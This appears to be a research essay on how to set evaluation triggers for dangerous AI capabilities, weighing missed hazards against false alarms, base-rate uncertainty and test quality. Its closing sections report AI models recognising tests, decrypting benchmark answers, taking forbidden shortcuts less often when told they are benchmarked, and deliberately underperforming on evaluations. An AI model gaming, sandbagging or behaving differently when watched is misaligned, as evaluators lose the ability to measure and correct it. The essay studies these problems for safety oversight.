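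To guard against flukes, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success is enough, whatever the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would therefore set off the trigger in 40% of ten-run tests and 64% of twenty-run tests, so the number of runs partly determines the trigger level.

The dollar figures do not explain why the line belongs at the first success, because the same calculation gives $49.9 billion of added harm, about 50 times the yardstick, for a model that never completes the simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger does not rest on those figures. They defend it as a visible change in what models can do, which outsiders can check. That is a good reason for choosing an indicator, but it does not establish whether the response is worth its cost at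 that level.

### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues keep the same equation, with harm measured in casualties, but choose not to put numbers in it. Analysts can check estimates of cybercrime against records of real breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. The number of attempts is close to zero, no one has observed a success rate, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can offer judgements, but there are too few past attacks to test them against.

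No available test combines coverage of the whole process, room for models to improve, and outside validation. Models already do very well on questions about planning, but the harder barriers are physical, such as obtaining materials and handling them skilfully. Anterola and colleagues describe a trigger for later use that would fire if expert estimates implied that a model might double an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with the physical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates.

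A developer that cannot estimate M can still calculate how large M must be to justify the safeguards. If safeguards cost $50 million and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous, they are worth buying if they would prevent more than $1 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model. Experts who cannot agree on the expected harm may still agree on whether it exceeds $1 billion.

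### What delay costs

The evidence on the other side of the ratio comes from economic models. Gan models a leading lab that divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months if the lab proceeds at full speed. Gan puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control during that period at 75%, following the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

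Under one policy, the lab first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then develops its models along the original path, up to a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research turns out to be more productive, a version with seven and a half months of preparation reduces that loss to 4.1%.

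If the danger was never there, that lost value is part of the damage from a false alarm. The size of the loss depends heavily on the period counted, since customers lose all of the value over the first two years under the 13% policy. The calculation also leaves out any harm from a rival taking the lead, because Gan represents the rival only as a limit on delay.

Gan does not estimate how bad a catastrophe would be, but by the figures given, a loss ratio of 20 would mean that losing control of AI is about four times as bad as losing five years of the lab's services. Most people would probably think it far worse, so if the scenario is roughly right about the danger, the ratio for this policy is well above 20.

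*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a larger sacrifice, giving up transformative AI altogether. Its baseline assumes that such AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year and that society discounts future benefits by 3% a year. Even then, society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. By the formula, that threshold implies that extinction is about 356 times as bad as forgoing the growth. The result depends on the discount rate and on how strongly people dislike risk, but it is useful because the assumed benefits are generous.

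### When a miss could mean extinction

If a miss could end humanity and the loss is infinite, the trigger should fire whatever the evidence. If the loss is very large but finite, whether it should do so depends on how likely the hazard is. At a loss ratio of 356 and a base rate of 10%, the best trigger in the running example fires on 96% of harmless models. If only one model in 1,000 were hazardous, the best trigger would fire on about 8% of harmless models.

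The response may also affect the risk of extinction. A halt might give the lead to a less careful developer, or delay technology that would protect people from other dangers. Suppose a halt lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point if the hazard is present and raises it by 0.05 points if the hazard is absent. The loss ratio is then 20 however bad extinction is, because the loss from extinction multiplies both figures and cancels out. This reply works for drastic responses, but is much weaker for better security or extra testing, which carry hardly any such risk. For those responses, a very low trigger level is right.

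Some regulators give large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone would justify, but the weight is still finite. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the probability of an accident with ten deaths to one in 100,000 a year, and of one with 1,000 deaths to one in a billion. An accident with 100 times as many deaths must therefore be 10,000 times less likely. The rule works at the scale of an industrial accident, but if it were extended to the deaths of eight billion people, it would require a yearly probability below one in 10²², which no test of an AI model could demonstrate.

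### Values that people refuse to trade

Many people object to weighing lives against revenue at all. The protected values described earlier act as infinite costs in the formula, but a limit on risk can respect those values without making any cost infinite. In Britain's nuclear industry, an annual risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the expense of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call this standard vague and say it can hold back innovation.

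The objection then applies to the limit itself, because whoever chose one in 10,000 over one in 100,000 had to consider what people would lose under the stricter limit. Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always count when someone defines a limit, even if they no longer count when a company applies it. A trigger works the same way. The people who write it weigh the trade-offs in advance, so the people who run the test don't have to weigh lives against benefits when the result comes in.

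A developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, even if it refuses to weigh the harm from a missed hazard against the loss from a false alarm. That loss may include lives as well as money, since a false alarm could delay a model that would have sped up the discovery of a medicine.

### Who bears the costs

So far, M and F have included everyone's losses. A developer that sets its own trigger may count only its own losses. Suppose it bears the whole loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss, because an attack would mostly harm people outside the company. Society's loss ratio is 20, so the developer's is 2. The table shows how the lower ratio changes the best trigger in the running example.

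| | Using society's costs | Using the developer's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio | 20 | 2 |
| Act above a probability of | 4.8% | 33% |
| Trigger level | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| Hazardous models caught, out of 100 | 90 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 900 harmless models | 372 | 36 |
| Society's expected loss per model | 0.57 | 1.24 |

The developer's trigger is about one and a half standard deviations higher than society's and misses 60 hazardous models instead of 10. Society's expected loss more than doubles, and exceeds the 0.90 it would be if the developer skipped the test and added safeguards to every model. The higher trigger is still better for the developer, whose own expected loss would rise from 0.16 to 0.39 at society's trigger level.

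The gap may be wider because the developer pays the full cost of safeguards. If we take a tenth of the harm as the developer's share and then subtract that full cost, its loss ratio is only 1.1, and its best trigger catches 26 out of 100 hazardous models. A developer that responds to an alarm may also lose customers to a rival, but for society much of that loss is only a transfer of money between firms. But users bear some of the loss from a false alarm, so the developer may not bear all of it. If it bore half, its loss ratio would rise from 2 to 4.

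No one has measured what share of the cost of a miss a developer would bear. Damage to its reputation and exposure to lawsuits could make that share substantial, but the new state laws add little to it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, once the law takes effect in January 2027. These penalties apply to breaches such as failing to report an incident or to follow the company's framework, and they do not increase with the harm. The law's definition of a catastrophe includes $1 billion in property damage, a thousand times the maximum penalty for a first violation.

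Making developers pay for more of the harm would bring their loss ratio closer to society's. Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms, as Stan reported in September, which could have that effect if victims or the government could enforce it. Another option is to have someone other than the developer choose the trigger level. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits on risk, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives when outsiders bear the harm. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum for all companies, so that none benefits from a weaker trigger. SB 53 does not set one, since it penalises developers only for departing from their own frameworks.

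Regulators can have the opposite bias. The public may blame an official for a disaster but never notice a useful product that did not appear. An official who felt the whole loss from a miss but only a tenth of the loss from a false alarm would have a loss ratio of 200 and choose a trigger that fires on 91% of harmless models. In the running example, society's expected loss would then be 0.82, above the minimum of 0.57 but well below the 1.24 that results from the developer's choice.

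## Choosing a level when the base rate is uncertain

The formula for the trigger level uses the base rate as well as the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The running example assumes a base rate of 10%. A bank can estimate how common card fraud is by counting past cases, but a developer can't do the same for models that can guide a novice to a biological weapon, because no one has a record of which earlier models could.

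Counting harmless models does not help much in estimating the base rate. Suppose 50 earlier models all proved harmless. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary harmful model and one imaginary harmless one. This gives a 1/52, or about 2%, chance that the next model is harmful. An equally standard version adds half a model of each kind and gives about 1%. Both treat the next model as a random draw from the same pool, although its developer built it to be more capable than any of the 50.

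Risk estimates therefore come from models and expert judgement, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can use this discretion to reach a conveniently low figure. One remedy they suggest is asking different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody estimates the whole risk alone.

Governments face the same difficulty. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, but that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes any risk it rates as less likely than once in 100,000 years. This cutoff works only if officials can tell whether a new hazard falls above or below it. Kaivanto also objects to fixed cutoffs because the probability that is safe to ignore depends on the costs of missed hazards and false alarms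 and on the quality of the test.

### How far the level moves

The next table varies only the base rate in the invented example. Each row shows the best trigger for one assumed rate, and the last three columns give its expected loss per model if the true rate is 1%, 10% or 30%. Bold marks the cases where the assumed rate is correct.

| Assumed base rate | Trigger level | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Loss if truly 1% | Loss if truly 10% | Loss if truly 30% |
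|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.82 | 38% | 3.5% | **0.16** | 1.28 | 3.77 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 90% | 41% | 0.43 | **0.57** | 0.89 |
| 30% | −0.68 | 98.5% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.71 | **0.61** |

Three analysts who agree on the test and both costs could therefore recommend a trigger that rarely fires, one that fires on two-fifths of harmless models, or one that fires on three-quarters of them. The level depends on the logarithm of the odds, so in this example each tenfold change in the odds moves it by about 1.5 standard deviations, the distance between the average hazardous model and the average harmless one. Kaivanto calls base rates unusually powerful "levers" because a rate close to zero can outweigh any ordinary difference in costs.

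Guessing the base rate too low is worse than guessing it too high. Assuming 1% when the true rate is 10% adds 0.71 to the expected loss per model, while the opposite mistake adds 0.27. Across 1,000 models at a true rate of 10%, the trigger set for 1% misses 52 more hazardous models, each adding 20 units of loss, and avoids only 341 units from false alarms. At a true rate of 1%, the trigger set for 10% adds about 375 units from extra false alarms but avoids 105 by catching five more hazardous models. A developer choosing between these two triggers should use the one for 10% unless it is more than 72% sure that the true rate is 1%.

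An error in the assumed base rate matters less when the test is better. With a d′ of 3, assuming a base rate of 1% when the true rate is 10% adds about 0.18 to the expected loss, a quarter of what it adds with a d′ of 1.5.

### Averaging over the possible rates

The oldest remedy is to weight each possible base rate and take the weighted mean, p̄. Expected loss is linear in the base rate, so the average loss over all the possible rates equals the loss at their mean. We can therefore replace p with p̄ in the earlier formula for expected loss, and the best trigger is the one for a known base rate of p̄. A developer that considers 1% and 19% equally likely should set the same level, 0.22, as one that is certain of 10%. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988), using failures of nuclear power plants as its example, concludes more generally that the probability to use for a single event,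 with no further information to come, is the mean of the possible values, not the median.

Using the mean estimate of the base rate instead of the median can make a large difference to how many hazardous models the trigger catches. Suppose three experts put the base rate at 0.1%, 1% and 29%, and the developer trusts them equally. A trigger based on the mean, 10%, catches 90% of hazardous models, while one based on the median, 1%, catches 38%.

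But nearly all of that mean comes from the most worried expert's estimate. Without it, the mean falls to 0.55% and the best trigger catches only 24% of hazardous models. Averaging doesn't help the developer determine whether that expert is unusually perceptive or wrong. It replaces a dispute about the base rate with one about how to weight the experts, and no track record supports the weights either.

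The spread of possible rates matters if the developer can learn more before it acts. A developer that thinks 1% and 19% equally likely could cut its expected loss from 0.57 to an average of 0.40 by learning the true rate before setting the trigger, while one already certain of 10% would gain nothing. Spread also matters when many decisions share one unknown rate. If that rate turns out to be high, several misses may occur together, and a regulator may consider ten misses more than ten times as bad as one.

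### Minimax regret

A developer who doesn't find any set of weights on the possible base rates credible can use minimax regret to choose a trigger. A trigger's regret at a given base rate is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any trigger could achieve at that rate. The developer finds each trigger's largest regret across the possible base rates and picks the trigger for which it is smallest.

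If the base rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, the largest regret is always at one of the two ends. At 0% the best choice is never to fire and at 100% it is always to fire, and neither loses anything. Lowering the trigger level increases the regret at 0% and reduces it at 100%, so the best level makes them equal:

F × (false-alarm rate) = M × (1 − hit rate)

In the example, this gives a level of about −0.35, a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 64%. A developer who averaged over possible base rates would choose the same level if their mean were about 21%. The expected loss is 0.64 whatever the true base rate, so misjudging that rate doesn't raise the developer's expected loss.

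Minimax regret has a long history in climate economics, where researchers also have several credible models and no agreed way to weight them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to compare emissions policies across models and finds a case for faster cuts. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), minimax methods are the most widely used in the theory of choosing policies from data.

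*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) warns against confusing minimax regret with maximin, which considers only the worst outcome. The safeguards described earlier cost 20 units and prevent 420 of the 1,000 units of harm from a dangerous model. If the hazard is present, the total loss is 600 with the safeguards and 1,000 without them. If it is absent, the loss is 20 with the safeguards and zero without them. The worst outcomes all involve the hazard, so maximin requires safeguards on every model, whatever the test result. Minimax regret excludes the 580 units of harm that the safeguards cannot prevent, so it still gives some weight to false alarms.

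The main weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on the range of base rates considered. The level of −0.35 results from including the possibility that every model is hazardous. If the developer rules out rates below 1% and above 30%, the best level rises to 0.21, almost exactly the level for a known rate of 10%. The developer doesn't have to choose weights, but its choice of limits influences the level much as weights would.

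Evidence can sometimes narrow the range. Manski describes three clinicians whose records put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50% and 60%. Ranges from several AI risk models could be combined this way, but only if they describe the same hazard. If one team defines the hazard as any useful help to a novice and another defines it as a finished weapon, even a narrow overlap would be meaningless.

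When a planner can treat some cases differently from others, the minimax-regret choice is often a mixture. In the running example, a developer with no test would safeguard 20 of every 21 models. Manski defends such diversification as a way to balance two possible errors. It suits medical treatments better than weapons, because an attacker may need only one unprotected model.

### Capping the miss rate

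Another approach sets a limit on one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, describe the usual version, which caps false alarms. A cautious developer would cap misses instead. For bell curves of equal width, a cap of 5% gives:

trigger level = d′ − 1.645

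On a standard bell curve, 5% of cases lie beyond 1.645. In the example, the level is −0.14, and the trigger fires on 56% of harmless models. Tightening the cap from 5% to 1% would raise that share to 80%.

A cap is easy to state and can be set without estimating the base rate or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but any cap is right only for certain values of both. The 5% cap is the best choice only if a miss is about 34 times as bad as a false alarm at a base rate of 10%, or about 380 times as bad at a base rate of 1%. A developer that keeps the cap while its estimate of the base rate falls is therefore acting as though misses had become worse relative to false alarms.

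Verifying the cap is even harder, because nobody has enough models known to be capable of guiding a novice to a weapon. A developer would have to test 59 such models and catch every one to show with 95% confidence that a trigger misses no more than 5% of hazardous models.

### Keeping a range of probabilities

A developer can also say only that the base rate is between 1% and 30%, without settling on one number. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. It may be the most honest description of what the developer knows, but it often leaves the decision open. A score above 1.82 warrants a response at every rate in the range, and a score below −0.68 warrants none. The decision depends on the rate for scores between these two, which include those of 72% of harmless models and 61% of hazardous ones.

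The developer therefore needs a rule for choosing a trigger without knowing the exact base rate. A common cautious rule picks the trigger with the smallest expected loss at the least favourable rate in the range. Here that rate is 21%, where even the best trigger loses most, so the rule again gives a level of −0.35.

Under a cautious rule, the spread of possible base rates matters even for a single decision. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes an ambiguity-averse person as one who prefers options with known probabilities to those with unknown ones. If the base rate is "between 1% and 19%, equally likely either way", someone who averages treats it as 10% and sets the level at 0.22, while someone who follows the cautious rule sets it at −0.28.

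The cautious rule can also give conflicting recommendations before and after a test. Suppose a developer with a base-rate range of 1–30% has used the rule to set its trigger at −0.35, and a model then scores −0.5. The trigger doesn't fire. But given that score, the probability of the hazard could be as high as 6.2%, so not responding could have an expected loss of 1.23, while responding has a loss of at most 1. The rule therefore recommends a response when applied after the test, as it would for any score above −0.65. Averaging never produces this conflict. A developer that prefers the cautious rule has to decide in advance whether to apply it before or after the test, and a written trigger at least makes that choice visible.

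### Cost curves

Before arguing about which rule to use, a developer can check how much the choice matters. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, proposed a graph for this purpose. In a simple version, the horizontal axis is the base rate and the vertical axis is the expected loss. Each trigger level, a single point on the ROC curve, becomes a straight line:

loss = F × (false-alarm rate) + p × [M × (1 − hit rate) − F × (false-alarm rate)]

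The line for the trigger set for a 1% base rate rises from 0.03 on the left to 12.5 on the right. The line for the 10% trigger rises from 0.41 to 2.0, and the line for the minimax-regret trigger is flat at 0.64. The best trigger at each base rate is the one with the lowest line. The standard graph combines the base rate and the costs on the horizontal axis, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, so it can also show what happens when the loss ratio is uncertain.

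Knowing where the lines cross is often more useful than estimating the base rate. Of the triggers set for base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the 10% trigger is best when the true rate is between about 3.5% and 17%. Experts who disagree on the exact rate might still agree that it lies in that range.

The table compares the remedies at three possible true rates.

| Rule | Trigger level | False-alarm rate | Loss if truly 1% | Loss if truly 10% | Loss if truly 30% |
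|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1%, 10% and 30%, equally weighted | −0.02 | 51% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Minimax regret, range 1–30% | 0.21 | 42% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Minimax regret, any base rate | −0.35 | 64% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Misses capped at 5% | −0.14 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Highest rate in the range, 30% | −0.68 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

If the true rate is 10%, the losses under these rules range from 0.57 to 0.71, whereas a developer that confidently assumed 1% would lose 1.28. Choosing among the rules matters less than avoiding a confident low guess. The rules differ most when the hazard is rare, and the more cautious ones then produce losses several times the minimum of 0.16.

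Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pilot study of how governments should prepare for AI crises. They compared several decision rules that need no probabilities, and most ranked the possible preparations in nearly the same order. The evidence is thin because the team had rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice.

Cost curves can also rule out a bad test without an estimate of the base rate. Provost and Fawcett draw the tightest outward-bulging boundary around the ROC curves of all the available tests. A test whose curve never touches the boundary is never the best choice, whatever the base rate or the costs. For the remaining tests, the graph shows the cost of each choice, but someone still has to choose. Drawing the graph also requires the hit and false-alarm rates, which a developer may know no better than the base rate.

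### Making developers pay for uncertainty

These remedies treat the uncertainty as fixed, but developers could reduce it by disclosing more. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposed in July that regulators penalize developers for withholding information. The proposal adapts international banking rules to models that developers use inside their own companies. Regulators use macro-prudential rules to look for risks building up across a whole industry, not just in one firm.

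One of the proposed indicators multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach, meaning how many systems and users the model could affect. Each score has an interval around it, and the requirements depend on the upper end. Mehta illustrates this with an invented model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

| | Autonomy | Reach | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
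| Best estimate | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ |
| Upper end | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵. The best estimate for the model is below that threshold, but the upper end of the interval is not. This gives the developer a reason to disclose more, since doing so could narrow the interval and lead to lighter requirements.

The strength of that reason depends on where the tiers begin. Mehta attributes the wide interval for autonomy to the developer's incomplete account of the tools its model can use. If full disclosure confirmed the autonomy score of 0.70, the indicator would fall only to 5.25 × 10²⁵, and the model would stay in the strictest tier. Confirming the reach score of 0.15 would lower the indicator to 3.8 × 10²⁵ and move the model out of that tier. A developer would therefore gain from confirming the reach score, but not from confirming the autonomy score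 alone. If the requirement rose smoothly with the indicator, the developer would gain from confirming either.

The rule also rewards developers only for disclosing favourable evidence. A developer that knows its model's autonomy score is 0.85 gains nothing by proving it, and one that knows the true score is 0.95 is better off not disclosing it. Mehta recognises that developers may conceal progress or manipulate the scores, as banks did when they chose favourable assumptions for their own risk calculations. The proposed defences include standard scoring tables, outside audits and penalties for misreporting.

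Without those defences, a developer that honestly reported a wide interval would face stricter rules than one that claimed to be certain. That would encourage what Manski calls "incredible certitude", giving exact predictions that the evidence cannot support. The regulator or a fixed procedure therefore has to set the interval.

In the running example, a regulator that used the top of a 1–30% range would set the trigger at −0.68. If disclosure lowered the top to 10%, the trigger would rise to 0.22 and the false-alarm rate would fall from 75% to 41%, a substantial reward for a developer whose models are harmless. But no developer can disclose some of the unknowns, such as how many terrorists will try to build a weapon. Using the top of the range for those makes the trigger stricter without giving anyone a reason to disclose more, so the regulator has to justify the extra caution by the harm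 a miss would cause.

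## How well AI evaluations separate dangerous from safe models

Each trigger level corresponds to a point on a test's ROC curve, and the quality of the test determines the curve. The table shows the best trigger for tests of different quality in the running example, where the base rate is 10% and the loss ratio is 20.

| Discriminability (d′) | Trigger level | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
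|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fires | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −1.35 | 97% | 91% | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 90% | 41% | 0.57 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 94% | 18% | 0.27 |

Raising d′ from 1.5 to 2.5 halves the expected loss. Out of 1,000 models, false alarms fall from 372 to 158 and misses from 10 to 6. Changing the trigger level on the weaker test could not achieve this, because its expected loss of 0.57 is already the lowest possible for that test. A test with a d′ of 0.5 is hardly worth running, since adding safeguards to every model without testing gives only a slightly higher expected loss.

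Without a set of models known to be hazardous, nobody can calculate d′ for a real test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. The evidence is therefore indirect, consisting of theory about how tests miss dangers and measurements of the faults that make tests less informative.

### A model of tests that miss dangers

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a developer or auditor who tracks AI systems as they become more dangerous. It places all tests on a single scale, ordered by the severity of the danger each can detect. A system always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level. Tests below that level can miss what the system can do, and the "test-sensitivity rate" describes how likely they are to detect it at each point on the scale. The evaluators estimate the system's level as the highest level of danger that any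 test detects.

Suppose a model's true level is Y. The estimate is at or below some lower level z only if every test between z and Y misses. To find the probability of that, divide the interval into thin slices and multiply together the chances that each slice detects nothing. If the sensitivity rate is a constant, k, the result is:

probability that the estimate is at or below z = e^(−k(Y − z))

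If the rate varies, the integral of the rate from z to Y replaces k(Y − z). With a constant rate, the estimate is too low by an average of about 1/k once the model is well above the bottom of the scale. The formula also gives the chance that evaluators have noticed a model passing the hazard level, H:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−k(Y − H))

This is zero when the model first reaches the hazard level and rises as the model moves further past that level. Evaluators who wait for proof that a model has reached the hazard level will therefore always find out late.

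In the simulations, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10. Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with a weak one with a quarter of its sensitivity. "Missed" in the table means that the evaluators still haven't noticed the crossing when danger reaches the top of the scale. The lag is the average delay when they do notice.

| Test coverage | Missed, strong tests | Missed, weak tests | Lag, strong tests | Lag, weak tests |
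|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even across the scale, hazard level at 5 | almost none | just under 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Very thin above 6, hazard level at 5 | about 10% | 40% | just under 0.5 | 1.27 |
| Very thin above 6, hazard level also above 6 | over 80% | over 80% | about 1 | about 1 |

The shorter lag for weak tests in the second row is misleading because it leaves out the many crossings evaluators never notice. Results get worse when coverage is thin above the hazard level, because only tests above that level can reveal that a model has passed it. But when Bova and colleagues concentrated tests there instead, with thin coverage up to 6 and dense coverage beyond, the lag grew by about one time step and evaluators badly underestimated the danger in the meantime.

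They therefore advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the frontier choose their next tests using estimates that are already too low, so their errors build up. If they test only for the hazard level, they can't see models approaching it and may have no response ready when one reaches it. Starting late also makes good coverage more expensive, since evaluators must build the same tests in less time and know less about how quickly danger is rising.

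Another simulation shows how competition could create false confidence. Developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for fast releases grow. The early tests track danger well until models become too capable for them, and just past the hazard level the tests underestimate danger by much more. Developers could not foresee this from the tests' good record on weaker models.

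These numbers are illustrative, because Bova and colleagues did not fit the model to real evaluations, which rarely fall on a single scale of severity. To keep the mathematics simple, they also assumed that a test never detects a danger that isn't there. Their estimator can therefore miss a hazard but cannot overstate one, so extra tests can only help in this model. A developer whose trigger is at the hazard level would never have a false alarm, and would have to consider only the cost of missed hazards.

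Real tests can give scores that are too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information online and decrypted the answers. This is worrying in other ways, but a high score obtained this way is poor evidence of search skill. Such errors matter more when evaluators use the highest result from many tests, because one inflated score can determine the estimate.

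### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools or more attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. The score of a model tested without such help therefore mainly reflects one way of testing it, and an attacker may use a different one.

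*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set a threshold for troubleshooting biological laboratory protocols at the average error rate of human experts, 41.3%. Leading models already had error rates close to that figure with little elicitation, and the report warns that they might cross the threshold with more. Whether a trigger based on this threshold fired could therefore depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the models' abilities. The report did not measure how much a stronger effort would have changed the results.

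Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities from testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside evaluators tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a filter stopped some prompts from reaching the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered these prompts instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out when. The API returned a refusal, which an evaluator could score as a failure. Neither result measures what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past the filter.

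In its tests of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound on the model's ability. This protects against missed hazards but makes false alarms more likely, because the model may have refused questions it could not have answered.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close together that it no longer separates them well. This can happen below 100%, for example if some questions are faulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. Small differences between leading models on a saturated test mean little, but few researchers check for this. In a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, also cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

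A saturated test can be good enough to justify stronger safeguards but useless for deciding whether to halt training. Suppose that in the running example every model above the harmless average gets full marks. Half of harmless models and 93% of hazardous ones then get full marks, and the developer cannot set a trigger any higher. This hardly matters for the stronger safeguards, with their loss ratio of 20, because firing at full marks has an expected loss of 0.58, compared with 0.57 at the best trigger level. For a halt to training, the loss ratio was only 3 and the best trigger level was 1.48, which the saturated test cannot measure. In units of the loss from a needless halt, firing at full marks would have an expected loss of 0.47, compared with 0.30 for never halting.

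In biology, Anterola and colleagues report that models have saturated a set of long written questions about planning an attack. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52%, far above the expert baseline of about 22%. The test leaves room for higher scores, so it can still rank models, but passing the expert baseline no longer distinguishes one leading model from another.

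Trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help resemble the real danger more closely, but they are small and expensive. Anthropic's trials measured how much a model improved the protocols that participants wrote, and the company had said in advance that a twofold improvement would be a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later drop could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected the trial and given less help than it could.

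Later results are no easier to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a biology exercise in which participants used Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, but objected that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic has used the term "zone of ambiguity" for results that neither establish a danger nor rule it out.

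A saturated test can also produce an alarm that is hard to use. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company cautioned that the test appeared saturated, so the score was weak evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

### Models that recognise tests

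A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* by giving 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about every record, such as whether the main purpose of the interaction was to complete a task or to evaluate the model taking part in it.

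Each model's score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, these scores would correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.7. Current models would then tell tests from real use about as well as the invented test in the running example separates hazardous models from safe ones.

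These measurements also depend on how the models are questioned. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Studying a model's internal workings avoids that assumption, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six of the openly available models it examined.

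A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Anthropic looked for changes in behaviour in audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, evaluators can't use the 43% figure to adjust a test score.

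*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how a model's behaviour changes when it is told that a task is part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, lowering the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic's assessment of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, found that it recognised tests much more often than its predecessors, with "only modest behavioral effects".

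Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, while most triggers depend on what models can do. A capability score is too low only if the model performs below its ability, and OpenAI has found that its GPT-6 Astra can deliberately do this on evaluations without detection when researchers push it to. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it does not show that the model underperforms unprompted. OpenAI added in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

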